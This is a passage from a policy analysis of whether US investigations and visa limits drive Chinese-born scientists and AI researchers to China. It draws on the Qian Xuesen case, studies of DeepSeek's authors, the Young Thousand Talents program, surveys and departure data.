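### What the Qian case can establish

Qian's case shows that suspicion can lead a country to lose someone who goes on to lead a rival's weapons program. It also complicates the reply from supporters of restrictions that a few people matter more than the number who leave, because Qian was one of those few and the government drove him out.

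But Qian's case cannot show how often restrictions send talent to a rival state. He is famous because of his work in China, unlike most of the other 120 or so detained intellectuals. Finding the typical outcome would require tracing what happened to all of them. One of Qian's cousins, also an engineer, stayed in the United States, became a citizen and later was a chief engineer at Boeing.

The government also treated Qian very differently from most researchers today. It ordered him deported but blocked his exit for years before lethim leave. Today's visa rules and investigations may persuade people to leave, but they do not usually hold them in the country. Supporters of restrictions could argue that detaining Qian delayed China's missile program by up to five years. Critics could reply that he had planned only a visit and that the detention made him unwilling to return. Both arguments are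 guesses about what he would have done if the government had left him alone.

China also had very few people with Qian's experience in 1955. He could train a generation of engineers and tell the government what to build, although China had Soviet help too, and its first ballistic missile was a copy of a Soviet one. China now has a large AI industry and trains many of its own researchers, so an ordinary returnee adds much less. The closest modern equivalent to Qian would be someone who had led the training of a top American model and knew things that no one in China did.

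Some officials have exaggerated what Qian took with him. A 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing treated his move as an unauthorized transfer of Titan missile technology. Aftergood (2008) showed in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel* that this was impossible, because the government awarded the first Titan development contract in October 1955, after Qian had left. He brought China general expertise and experience running a research program.

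### Narrow controls and the problem of AI

Most of these critics want to keep some restrictions. In *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026), Yang, who heads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, told Congress that Chinese espionage is a real threat but asked for "precise, intelligence-driven enforcement" in place of a "sledge-hammer" approach. The Asian American Scholar Forum wanted universities and funding agencies to handle disclosure errors through administrative penalties. It also asked prosecutors to set a cutoff date and not pursue collaborations from before then, when the government had encouraged such work or its rules were unclear. In January 2026 Congress removed spending bill language that could have revived the China Initiative, a change the group celebrated in *Community Victory* (2026).

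Simon calls his version "smart openness". Teaching and fundamental research would stay open by default, with extra controls only on a published and regularly updated list of sensitive areas. His examples are advanced chipmaking, military-relevant uses of AI and technologies already under export control. Officials would assess each project's risk and could consider a researcher's nationality, but could not decide on that basis alone. The government would pay for university compliance offices, since universities without expert staff tend to forbid more than the law requires. He would also make visas more predictable and give science and engineering graduates a clearer path to permanent residence.

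Supporters of restrictions can reply that sensitive work is hard to separate from ordinary work in AI. Simon's list covers military uses, but an engineer who learns to train large models by building a shopping assistant can apply the same skill to intelligence analysis. Qian's case supports this reply, since officials found no secrets in his papers and he spent his last American years on unclassified research.

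In Yaffe's article, Li questioned the idea of theft from university laboratories: "Steal what? Steal published results?" This is a good argument against treating basic research as secret, but it leaves out tacit knowledge.

Restricting who can access information might be more workable than restricting how it is eventually used. The most valuable unpublished knowledge about training AI models is concentrated in a few companies. These companies could limit which employees, of any nationality, see model weights (the numbers that a trained model runs on), chip designs and records of failed training runs. University research meant for publication could stay open. But employees who need access for their jobs would still learn from it and could still leave.

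Excluding Chinese nationals from those teams would address that risk, but American companies would lose some of their best researchers, who would then have a reason to go home. The remaining option is to persuade them to stay. Hannas and colleagues, who worry more than Simon does about technology reaching China, also recommend faster citizenship for top scientists and an end to prosecutions for marginal infractions.

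## The case that China's own pull and training matter more than American policy

A third camp doubts that American policy has much effect on where Chinese AI researchers end up, an assumption that supporters and critics of the restrictions share. Most of the people who build AI in China have never studied or worked in the United States, so American visa rules could not have kept American skills from them or sent them home. Those who do return go for pay, family, status and the chance to lead important work. If this is right, the restrictions do little to keep skills out of China or to push researchers there, because China would have had roughly the same AI workforce without them.

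The scale of Chinese education supports this view. In 2020 China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, compared with about 500,000 in the United States. The figures come from 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post article by Damien Ma of the think tank Carnegie China. CSET's upper estimate of the number of students affected by Proclamation 10043, 5,000 a year, equals only 0.3 percent of those Chinese graduates. But that comparison overstates the case, because applicants to American doctoral programs are much stronger than the average graduate. Researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, are a fairer comparison group, and 69 percent of those with Chinese first degrees now work in China.

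Researchers who spend their careers in China can still get a form of American training. Kaiming He co-wrote the paper on ResNet, a neural network design that most generative AI models now draw on, at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. He later moved to the United States and is now a professor at MIT. American visa rules did not apply to his colleagues in Beijing.

### DeepSeek's authors

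The fullest study of who works at a leading Chinese AI company concerns DeepSeek, the start-up whose R1 model caused American technology stocks to fall in January 2025. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. It traces their moves between countries using the institutions they have listed over the years, as recorded in OpenAlex, an open catalog of research publications. Zegart and Johnston repeated the analysis for the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, after DeepSeek had published two more papers.

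| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

More than half of the authors with known affiliations had therefore never been affiliated with an institution outside China. The catalog listed no affiliations for 85 of the 356 authors. If all 85 had always worked in China, the domestic share would be 65 percent, and if none had, it would be 41 percent. The high end is more likely, since the authors with missing records in the first study had published very little and were probably junior staff.

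Of the 49 authors with American affiliations in the first study, 31 had spent just one year in the United States, which is too short for a doctorate. Nine had stayed for five years or more, and only three of those were still at American institutions.

But the minority with American experience, 80 authors in the 2026 data, were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. The 31 people who worked on all seven papers were also less likely than the rest to have spent their whole recorded careers in China; only ten had. Johnston and Zegart still see a role for American policy. They think the United States has trained valuable people and failed to keep them, and that it must compete harder for them.

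The citation figures may be misleading. A few highly cited people raise the average considerably. In the first study, the median author with American experience had 565 citations, against 249 for all authors. Some of the American affiliations also look doubtful, including a children's hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. OpenAlex may have merged some DeepSeek staff with other people of the same name. That would give them false American affiliations and other people's citations, making the American-trained group look larger and more distinguished than it is. Not all the authors do research, either. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model credits 30 people with labeling data and 17 with business and compliance work.

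The study's main limit is that it covers only people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China, but that figure is not the rate at which Chinese researchers go home. If 1,000 Chinese researchers moved to the United States, 950 stayed, 50 returned, and ten of the 50 joined DeepSeek, a study of DeepSeek would find those ten and miss the 950. Nearly everyone in it with American experience would seem to have returned.

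A return rate can only be measured among people who were in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions when NeurIPS accepted their papers in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Six years of investigations and visa limits had not driven most of these researchers out, which weakens the critics' case. China was recruiting throughout the same years, so the result also counts against the idea that its pull is irresistible. The sample is small and consists of people who already had positions in America, so it provides little evidence about students who were still deciding where to go.

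The DeepSeek study does establish that a company can build leading models with a staff trained mostly in China. This weakens the supporters' claim that a laboratory without people from American teams must repeat those teams' mistakes. It does not refute the claim, because DeepSeek had some people with American experience, and a few of them may have taught the others a great deal.

### Whom the Young Thousand Talents program attracted

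If China's pull is strong, its government should be able to attract the best researchers with money. The Young Thousand Talents program is a good test of this because some researchers turned down its formal offers. Between 2011 and 2017, it offered more than 3,500 researchers, mostly under 40, funding and benefits to move to China full time. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied its first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013, for a 2023 paper in *Science*. They compared 339 scientists who accepted with 73 who declined, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says*.

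Those who accepted were good. More than half had doctorates from the world's top 100 programs in science and engineering, and their output put them in the top 15 percent of early-career scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames. Those who declined were better, on average in the top 10 percent. SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary by a Stanford center that studies China's economy, gives the other differences:

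| Before the move | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants a year (2010 dollars) | $4,439 | $30,365 |

Scientists who accepted China's offer differed from those who declined much more in their jobs than in their output. Those who already ran a laboratory in America usually stayed there, while those who worked in another scientist's laboratory were more likely to accept. Wang told Axios that the returnees "didn't have the opportunity" to lead their own research in the United States and Europe. China's money was therefore most effective with able people who had not yet established their careers abroad.

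In their first seven years back, the returnees published 27 percent more papers than scientists with similar education and early output who had stayed in academic jobs abroad. They published 2.4 times as many papers as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. The last-author ratio fell to 1.4 once the researchers accounted for funding and team size, so much of the gain came from the money and staff China provided. The returnees gained most in fields with expensive laboratories, such as chemistry and the life sciences, and showed no such advantage in mathematics or theoretical physics.

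Scientists who move across the world to run a laboratory may be more ambitious than those with the same publication record who stay, so the matching can't rule out that they would have published more wherever they worked.

The dates are the most useful part of the study for the third camp. These scientists accepted years before the China Initiative or Proclamation 10043, so neither could have pushed them. But the dates also make the study less informative about the present. Secure faculty jobs seem to have kept the strongest people in America, and the study can't show whether they would have stayed if an investigation had threatened those jobs.

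China may since have become better at attracting strong scientists. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarizes a 2026 working paper that follows authors in elite journals and infers their ethnicity from their names. The number returning to China each year grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Over roughly the same period, stronger performers in the United States became about three percentage points more likely to return relative to weaker ones. Almost all of that change came from chemistry. The paper did not cover AI. Like chemistry, AI needs expensive equipment, but private companies supply much of it.

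### Pay and motives in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent evidence on why AI researchers return comes from the press, and much of that comes from recruiters. Hannah Miao and Jon Emont of the Wall Street Journal reported that headhunters in Beijing were courting Chinese-born staff at Meta, Google and OpenAI. *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026) sums up the pitch as Silicon Valley money without the headaches. Headhunters earn their fees when people move, so they have reason to overstate the pay and the number of people moving.

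The pay figures vary in quality. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts top packages at 20 million yuan a year, or about $2.8 million, citing a Chinese trade outlet that had interviewed recruiters. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that one robotics start-up advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist, but an advertisement does not prove that anyone received the money. Both figures are also for a few stars, so they do not show what an ordinary engineer would earn by leaving California.

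The best-documented move is Yao Shunyu's, from OpenAI to Tencent in September 2025. Chinese media speculated that his package could exceed 100 million yuan, about $14 million. Tencent called the figure a rumor without giving another, and Yao did not comment, according to The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI*. Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company had made him its chief AI scientist, and he also heads the departments that build its large language models and the computing systems behind them. Few American companies of Tencent's size would give a 28-year-old that much authority, so status is a plausible motive, though this is a guess. A former OpenAI colleague, Tian Yonglong, later joined him, according to The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team*.

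Yang Zhilin's reasons are clearer. When he finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, Apple was eager to hire him and he could have taken a postdoctoral post at Stanford or MIT, but he went back to China. His supervisor recalled that Yang thought he would always regret not trying to start a company, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). Yang later founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. A more generous visa policy would probably not have changed his mind, though a founder with several good offers is not a typical graduate.

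Competition among Chinese companies adds to the pull. ChinaTechNews reported that nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's main AI research team in a year, and that about 30 of them went to Tencent. A returnee who dislikes one employer can find another without leaving the country. A recruiter quoted in the same article thought only about a dozen Chinese companies could still afford to train large general models from scratch, so researchers who want to do that work have fewer choices.

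RIETI's *China in Transition*, an analysis from a Japanese government research institute, describes an official effort to attract returnees with money, social status and a part in national development, and to appeal to their cultural identity. Such appeals would work mainly on people with ties to China, which fits migration patterns. In 2025 there were 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every one who had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), even though China had introduced a visa for scientists and generous research grants. Pay and interesting work are presumably not enough to attract many foreigners.

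Nobody has counted these motives across a representative group of returnees. The available counts only cover where people work. The Economist found that 12 percent of Chinese NeurIPS researchers with graduate degrees from abroad were back in China in 2019, and 28 percent in 2025. Either a stronger pull or a stronger push would produce this large increase.

China's government may also be making the country less attractive to AI researchers. Semafor reported that the government was restricting overseas travel for AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, much as it does for nuclear scientists. For a researcher in California who wants to be able to return to visit friends and colleagues, those restrictions would be a reason not to take a job in China.

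### When a better offer meets an uncertain visa

The critics' best answer to the third camp is that push and pull multiply each other's effects. A researcher might value her American job at 100, on her own scale, and what she would have if she lost her visa and had to start again elsewhere at 20. A Chinese company makes her an offer worth 70, and later raises it to 80.

With a secure visa, she turns down both offers. If she thinks she has a 30 percent chance of losing it, her American job is worth only 76 to her (70 percent of 100 plus 30 percent of 20), so she still refuses the offer of 70 but accepts the offer of 80. Neither the better offer nor the doubtful visa would have moved her on its own. Asked why she left, she might truthfully mention only the new job, and a survey would count her as pulled by China.

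Strong Chinese offers therefore do not make American restrictions irrelevant. When China could offer her only 50, the United States could treat her badly with little risk of losing her. At 80, the same treatment would drive her away. The third camp is right about her only if the offer rises above 100, when she would leave even with a secure visa. Yang Zhilin may have been in that position, but most of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers evidently were not. We don't know how many researchers would stay with a secure visa but leave without one, and the amount of displacement the restrictions cause depends on that number.

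Some of DeepSeek's 145 home-grown authors may likewise have stayed in China because they expected American universities to be closed to them, but publication records don't include their reasons. The Economist reported that in 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers from more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China. Any of those students who then enrolled in Beijing will look home-grown in later data.

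The third camp relies on Ma's figures on Chinese training, but Ma does not draw its conclusion. According to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), he described the shift toward China as both a push and a pull, and credited the "formidable" industry that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have built. In his Washington Post article, he nevertheless urged the United States to lift the ban on Chinese graduate students, because American progress in AI depends heavily on people trained in China.

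## What the investigations of Chinese-born scientists did to departures

The China Initiative and the NIH inquiries threatened the jobs of many scientists at American universities after 2018, so their careers are one of the better tests of whether such threats send people to China. Scientists of Chinese origin left in growing numbers during this period, but it is much harder to say how many would have left anyway.

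### The record of the prosecutions

The Justice Department never defined what made a case part of the initiative, so outsiders had to count the cases themselves. *The US Crackdown on Chinese Economic Espionage Is a Mess* (2021), by Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao in MIT Technology Review, gives the fullest count, with 77 cases and more than 150 defendants. Only 19 cases, or 25 percent, included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both spying for a foreign government and ordinary theft of trade secrets. In 23 cases, or 30 percent, the main issue was whether academics had fully disclosed their Chinese ties. Many of the others concerned hacking or illegal exports.

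Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by then. Many cases were still open, and many defendants were in China, where American courts could not reach them, so the other three quarters had not all been acquitted.

Academics were a minority of the defendants, but their cases did the most damage to the initiative's reputation. According to Law360's *'Overheated'*, prosecutors indicted nearly two dozen of them, overwhelmingly over errors on government forms or alleged false statements to investigators, and more of the cases were dismissed than ended in conviction. The initiative became so controversial that prosecutors in two cases asked judges to bar any mention of it in court, as the engineering education magazine ASEE Prism (2022) reported.

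Guo and her co-authors found that 130 of the 148 individuals charged, or 88 percent, were of Chinese heritage. This figure alone is weak evidence of bias, because a program aimed at China-related crime would charge many people of Chinese heritage even if investigators were fair. According to the Justice Department's own description, preserved in the USC US-China Institute's *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2021), about 80 percent of economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state.

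*Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study in the Cardozo Law Review, used court records from a random sample of 136 Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2015, with 187 individual defendants. It inferred ethnicity from names and estimated that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely as other defendants to be innocent. Some causes of this disparity may be benign, as the study notes, but the pattern suggests that prosecutors were bringing weaker cases against Asian defendants well before 2018.

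Most of the scientists who came under suspicion never appeared in court. The FBI's director said in January 2022 that over 2,000 of the bureau's investigations concerned Chinese efforts to steal information and technology, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). Jeffrey Mervis reported in *Science* in 2023 that NIH inquiries into 246 scientists had ended with 103 of them losing their jobs. Those 103 were dismissed from American posts, but that does not mean they took Chinese ones.

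One set of investigations did cause departures, as officials intended. In the summer of 2020, FBI agents questioned visiting Chinese researchers in more than 20 cities about military ties, and prosecutors charged several with visa fraud. John Demers, the Justice Department's national security chief, said that December that more than 1,000 researchers linked to the Chinese military had left the United States. If he was right, this was the largest single departure the investigations caused, but it fits the supporters' argument better than the critics'. Researchers already employed by the Chinese military would probably have returned to it anyway, and leaving early limited what they could learn. The department abruptly dropped the visa cases in July 2021. Law360 reported that documents from the litigation showed some people within the FBI had doubted whether the scientists had broken the law.

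### What became of four professors

Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, the MIT engineer whose arrest led to the founding of the Asian American Scholar Forum, of omitting Chinese ties from an Energy Department grant application. More than 200 MIT colleagues signed an open letter after his arrest, according to the National Academies' *Case against U.S. Engineering Professor Gang Chen Is Dismissed*. Prosecutors then received new information about whether the alleged omissions would have mattered to the agency's review, and in January 2022 they concluded that they could "no longer meet our burden of proof at trial" (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022). Chen returned to work at MIT.

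Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, was the first of these professors to stand trial. Prosecutors said he had hidden his relationship with a Chinese university while taking research money from NASA, which Congress bars from funding bilateral work with China. A jury deadlocked in June 2021, and the judge acquitted him that September. Tennessee reinstated him with tenure and gave him $300,000 to restart his research, according to WMOT's *University of Tennessee at Knoxville reinstates professor acquitted of ties to China* (2022). Halo's *Anming Hu*, a profile in a directory of researchers, still listed him at Tennessee in February 2026.

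Feng (Franklin) Tao has had a much longer ordeal. Agents arrested the University of Kansas chemical engineer in 2019 after an anonymous tipster accused him of espionage. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but they said he had concealed work for Fuzhou University in China. In April 2022 a jury convicted him of three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions a few months later, according to ABC News' *Court voids last conviction of Kansas researcher*. In July 2024 an appeals court reversed the false-statement conviction because the government had not shown that the statement could have influenced any decision by a funding agency, according to Colorado Lawyer's *United States v. Tao*.

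Kansas had fired Tao and did not take him back. In January 2026 a federal judge let his discrimination claims against the university proceed (Bloomberg Law's *Kansas Professor Advances Claims Over ‘China Initiative’ Ouster* (2026)). In April he accepted a post without tenure in Arizona, and in July he filed a second lawsuit accusing Kansas of retaliating against him for the first (KMUW's *Kansas professor falsely accused of espionage wants university to pay for firing* (2026)).

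Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist, is the only one of the four whose conviction stands, and the only one who moved to China. A jury found him guilty in December 2021 of lying to federal investigators about his role in the Thousand Talents program and of tax offenses over money a Chinese university had paid him. He spent two days in prison and six months confined to his home. While he was still under court supervision, a judge allowed him at least three trips to China in 2024, one of them for "employment networking", according to a Reuters investigation in Malay Mail (2026). He moved to Shenzhen on 28 April 2025.

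Lieber now directs i-BRAIN, an institute for brain-computer interfaces within the Shenzhen Medical Academy of Research and Translation (SMART). SMART's *Charles M. Lieber* page lists him as an investigator, and Tsinghua SIGS, Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, lists him as a professor. His institute counts as a state laboratory because the city government provides all of SMART's budget, about $153 million in 2026. The institute has its own machine for printing microscopic circuits, whereas at Harvard he shared equipment with more than 1,600 users a year. It also has space in a primate research center with 2,000 cages.

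Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, called Lieber "Exhibit A" for the weakness of American legal tools, since a conviction had not stopped him from taking his skills to China. Critics of the initiative can cite the same case, because Lieber had worked for China only part-time while running a Harvard laboratory that received over $8 million from the Pentagon from 2009 onward. The prosecution ended his Harvard career, and he then went to work for China full-time. But he is an American who lied about money, so his move is little evidence of how honest Chinese-born scientists respond to suspicion.

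Chen, Hu and Tao are closer to the people the critics have in mind. All three took up American posts again after the cases against them failed, so even an arrest evidently does not send everyone to China. But the three are not typical, because they were prominent and had lawyers and public support. Lu Wuyuan, whom the NIH investigated but whose case never reached a court, did go to Fudan.

### Fear, and plans to leave

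Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona ran one of the more useful surveys with the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans. Between May and July 2021, they wrote to all scientists with Chinese names at 83 American universities and to a random sample of other scientists there. Lee and Li reported in *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* that 1,949 people replied, including postdocs and graduate students. They asked both groups the same questions, so their results can separate fear of the investigations from ordinary dissatisfaction with academic life.

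| Share of respondents who | Chinese descent | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Felt considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance | 50.7% | 11.7% |
| Had limited communication with collaborators in China* | 40.6% | 12.8% |
| Had decided not to involve China in future projects* | 23.8% | 5.8% |
| Said the FBI investigations or the China Initiative had affected their plans to stay (noncitizens only) | 42.1% | 7.1% |

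*Among those who had recently done research involving China.

Low pay or a poor job market would not easily explain the 35-point gap in the last row. But only 6.8 percent of the people contacted replied, and those with a grievance may have been the most willing. Some respondents who said the initiative had "affected" their plans may have been thinking of Europe, as one physics student was, or may only have begun to worry.

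Xie and colleagues surveyed only faculty of Chinese origin. The Asian American Scholar Forum distributed the survey through its members and eleven professional associations between December 2021 and March 2022. Nobody knows how many people received it, so there is no response rate. Of the respondents, 35 percent felt unwelcome in the United States, 42 percent were afraid of conducting research, and 72 percent did not feel safe. The 72 percent includes 51 percent who said they felt unsafe and 21 percent who were unsure.

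Among respondents who had held federal grants, 45 percent said they had considered not applying for new ones. Of those, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes on the forms. Prosecutors had charged several professors over such mistakes. Sixty-one percent of all respondents had thought about leaving the country. Slightly under half had considered moving somewhere in Asia and about as many somewhere outside it, with many naming both.

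The results for computer scientists are the most relevant to AI. Xie and colleagues grouped them with engineers and found that this group was more fearful than mathematicians and physical scientists and more inclined to avoid federal grants, but no more likely to consider moving abroad. One possible reason is that they could take jobs at American companies instead. Assistant professors, who usually do not yet have tenure, were more likely than full professors to consider leaving.

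People consider leaving for many reasons, and considering it doesn't commit them to going. In March 2025 the journal *Nature* polled more than 1,600 researchers of all origins in the United States, and about 75 percent said they were considering leaving, according to RIETI. That is higher than the figure for Chinese-origin faculty at the end of the China Initiative. The readers who responded were not a random sample either, but far fewer than three quarters of researchers in the United States have since emigrated.

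### The count of departures

To find out who had moved, Xie and colleagues used Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that records the institutions authors list on their papers. They identified scientists of Chinese descent by matching authors against 832 common surnames, then looked for those whose first paper listed an American address and who later published with only foreign addresses. They dated each departure to the first paper after the author's last use of an American address. If a chemist's last paper with a Michigan address appeared in 2018 and her next one, from Nanjing, in 2020, she would count as leaving in 2020.

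*Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarizes a 2023 PNAS study. Between 2010 and 2021, 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States left the country. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent. Departures there therefore roughly quadrupled, from about 430 a year to about 1,760, while departures elsewhere rose from about 470 to about 865.

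Even the 2021 figure is well below the number of new arrivals in American science. Chinese students on temporary visas earned 5,730 American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and about 87 percent of such graduates in the preceding years had intended to stay. At that rate, one year's graduates would add about 5,000 scientists, almost twice as many as left for all destinations in 2021.

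### How much the investigations added

Departures had already been rising for years when the initiative began. The Stanford summary reports that they rose 75 percent afterward and treats this as evidence of a push. An earlier version of the paper by Xie and colleagues gives yearly counts of moves to China by field. These counts are somewhat lower than the published totals, but they allow a rough check of whether the rise exceeded the earlier trend. In the table below, the "steady number" column shows what the 2021 count would have been if the yearly count had kept growing by the average number of people added each year from 2010 to 2018. The "steady percentage" column assumes that it kept growing at the same percentage rate as in those years.

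| Moves to China | 2010 | 2018 | 2021, actual | 2021, steady number | 2021, steady percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 77 | 196 | 298 | 241 | 278 |
| Mathematics and physical science | 149 | 416 | 639 | 516 | 611 |
| Life science | 131 | 393 | 478 | 491 | 593 |
| All fields, including social science | 370 | 1,062 | 1,490 | 1,322 | 1,577 |

About 170 more scientists moved to China in 2021 than the earlier trend would have produced under the steady-number assumption, but about 90 fewer than it would have produced under the steady-percentage assumption. Whether the initiative appears to have had an effect depends on which assumption is used, and the data from before 2018 are not enough to tell which is right. In engineering and computer science, between 20 and 57 more people moved than projected under either assumption, though only some of them were AI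 researchers.

The life sciences do not fit the critics' argument well, because the NIH inquiries fell on that field, yet its moves to China in 2021 were below both projections. Xie and colleagues found that the slowdown came from junior scientists, and that departures of experienced life scientists, with 25 or more papers, increased after 2019. Since the inquiries concerned established grant holders, an effect should appear in roughly this experienced group, but the group is too small for the increase to show in the total.

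Two features of the data could make the rise after 2018 look larger than it was. First, some scientists listed an American and a Chinese university at once. Suppose one of them moved his laboratory to Shanghai in 2015 but kept an adjunct title in Texas until 2020, when the investigations made it risky. His papers would show him leaving the United States in 2020. Xie and colleagues note that dual affiliations fell sharply by 2021. Second, the records end in December 2021, so a scientist who happened to list only a Chinese address that year counts as gone, even if she published from Ohio again the next year. If she had done the same in 2015, her later papers in the data would have corrected the error.

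The pandemic probably had the opposite effect. China closed its borders to most travelers in 2020, and flights were scarce. One scientist told Xie and colleagues that he had quit his academic post over what he saw as an anti-Chinese atmosphere, and that his family would have left the United States for good if travel had been possible. Papers appear a year or more after the work, so many people frightened by the investigations in 2020 or 2021 would have shown up in the records only after the study ended. But the pandemic also brought a wave of anti-Asian hostility, which gave people a reason to leave unrelated to the Justice Department.

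The share of leavers who chose China also began rising before the initiative. It had reached about 55 percent in 2015, three years earlier, according to ICAS's *Coming Home*. Better-funded Chinese universities are the most likely reason for that part of the increase, and they kept improving afterward.

A second measure, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), shows a more abrupt change. In 2017 the United States gained a net 4,292 published scientists from other countries, and China gained 116. By 2021 China was gaining 2,408 and the United States was losing scientists, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Abandoning the US, more scientists go to China* (2023). But these net figures also fall when fewer foreigners arrive, and few could get to the United States during the pandemic. The figures also cover scientists of every nationality.

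Neither set of numbers has a comparison group, such as Indian or Korean scientists in the same American departments. Lee and Li used one to study fears and plans but did not track who moved. Without a comparison group for actual departures, the evidence makes it believable that the investigations led somewhat more scientists to leave, mainly senior ones. It does not support the claim that they caused most of the departures up to 2021.

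### Since the initiative ended

When the Justice Department dropped the initiative's name in February 2022, it said it would return to the original emphasis on espionage and trade-secret theft. Funding agencies took over much of the work of policing disclosure. The White House had told them that January to standardize the forms on which researchers list foreign posts and support. The CHIPS and Science Act, passed that August, defined a "malign" talent program by its sponsor, such as an institution in China or Russia, and by its terms, such as a duty to hand over intellectual property or recruit colleagues. Since May 2024, the National Science Foundation has required senior researchers to certify, when they apply for a grant and every year it lasts, that they belong to no such program. Guidelines from July 2024 also call for universities with more than $50 million a year in federal research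 money to run research-security programs.

These rules address one complaint in Lee and Li's survey, where scientists repeatedly said they could not tell which collaborations were allowed. But the rules also require more forms, and some professors were already afraid in 2021 of making a mistake on one. The rules may also make prosecution easier. Tao won his appeal because his false statement had no bearing on an agency's decision, but a certification that determines whether someone can receive a grant clearly does.

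Some members of Congress want to revive the initiative. The House of Representatives voted 237 to 180 in September 2024 to create a successor, but the Senate did not act, and a later attempt through a spending bill failed in January 2026. Investigations of individual professors continue without a special program. In March 2025, FBI agents searched the homes of XiaoFeng Wang, a computer security researcher at Indiana University, which dismissed him the same day.

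Departures have continued. By early September 2026, more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists had left senior American posts for China that year, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). One was Chen Ye, a specialist in semiconductor quality control who joined Zhejiang University after nearly two decades in industry, where the rules on federal grants would have mattered little. ICAS reports that 50 tenure-track scholars left the United States in the first half of 2025. It sets this beside the 2,621 departures of 2021, but the older count also included postdocs and anyone else who published, so the two are not comparable.

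Recent moves are even harder to attribute to suspicion than earlier ones. Yisu Zhou, a sociologist at Duke Kunshan University, told Times Higher Education that science policy in Trump's second term had accelerated the exodus, and stressed China's steadier funding. Cuts to American research budgets affect scientists of every origin, as the *Nature* poll suggests. A Chinese-born chemist who loses a grant and moves to Hangzhou in 2026 might have stayed if her funding had continued, even with the FBI asking questions about her colleagues.

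Sheehan and Zhuang found that only ten of the 100 AI researchers they studied had gone back to China by 2025, but they described those ten as "very high impact". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute worries about the tacit knowledge such people take with them. She also thinks a larger loss may come from doctoral students who never arrive, since they would have become the next generation of American faculty.

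## What visa limits did to where AI researchers study and work

Unlike the investigations, visa limits mostly affect people who have not yet started work in the United States. Many of them change their plans without leaving a record, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from visa refusals, doctoral students' online CVs, and counts of the institutions listed on AI papers. These sources suggest that the United States has kept most of the Chinese AI researchers it already had but attracts a smaller share of new ones.

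### How many students the 2020 ban stopped

CSET's *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021) estimates that Proclamation 10043 could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. The estimate starts from Chinese universities' published reports on what their graduates do next. The 2019 figures for eleven universities with military ties or on the Entity List show that about 2,850 graduates went straight on to further study in the United States. The estimated range is higher to allow for people the reports miss, such as graduates who first worked for Huawei or who held a Chinese government scholarship.

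CSET's minimum of 2,850 may be slightly too high, because it covers graduates in every subject and the ban exempts fields with no bearing on military-civil fusion. Probably fewer than half of Chinese master's students in the United States study STEM subjects, though the share must be higher among graduates of engineering universities.

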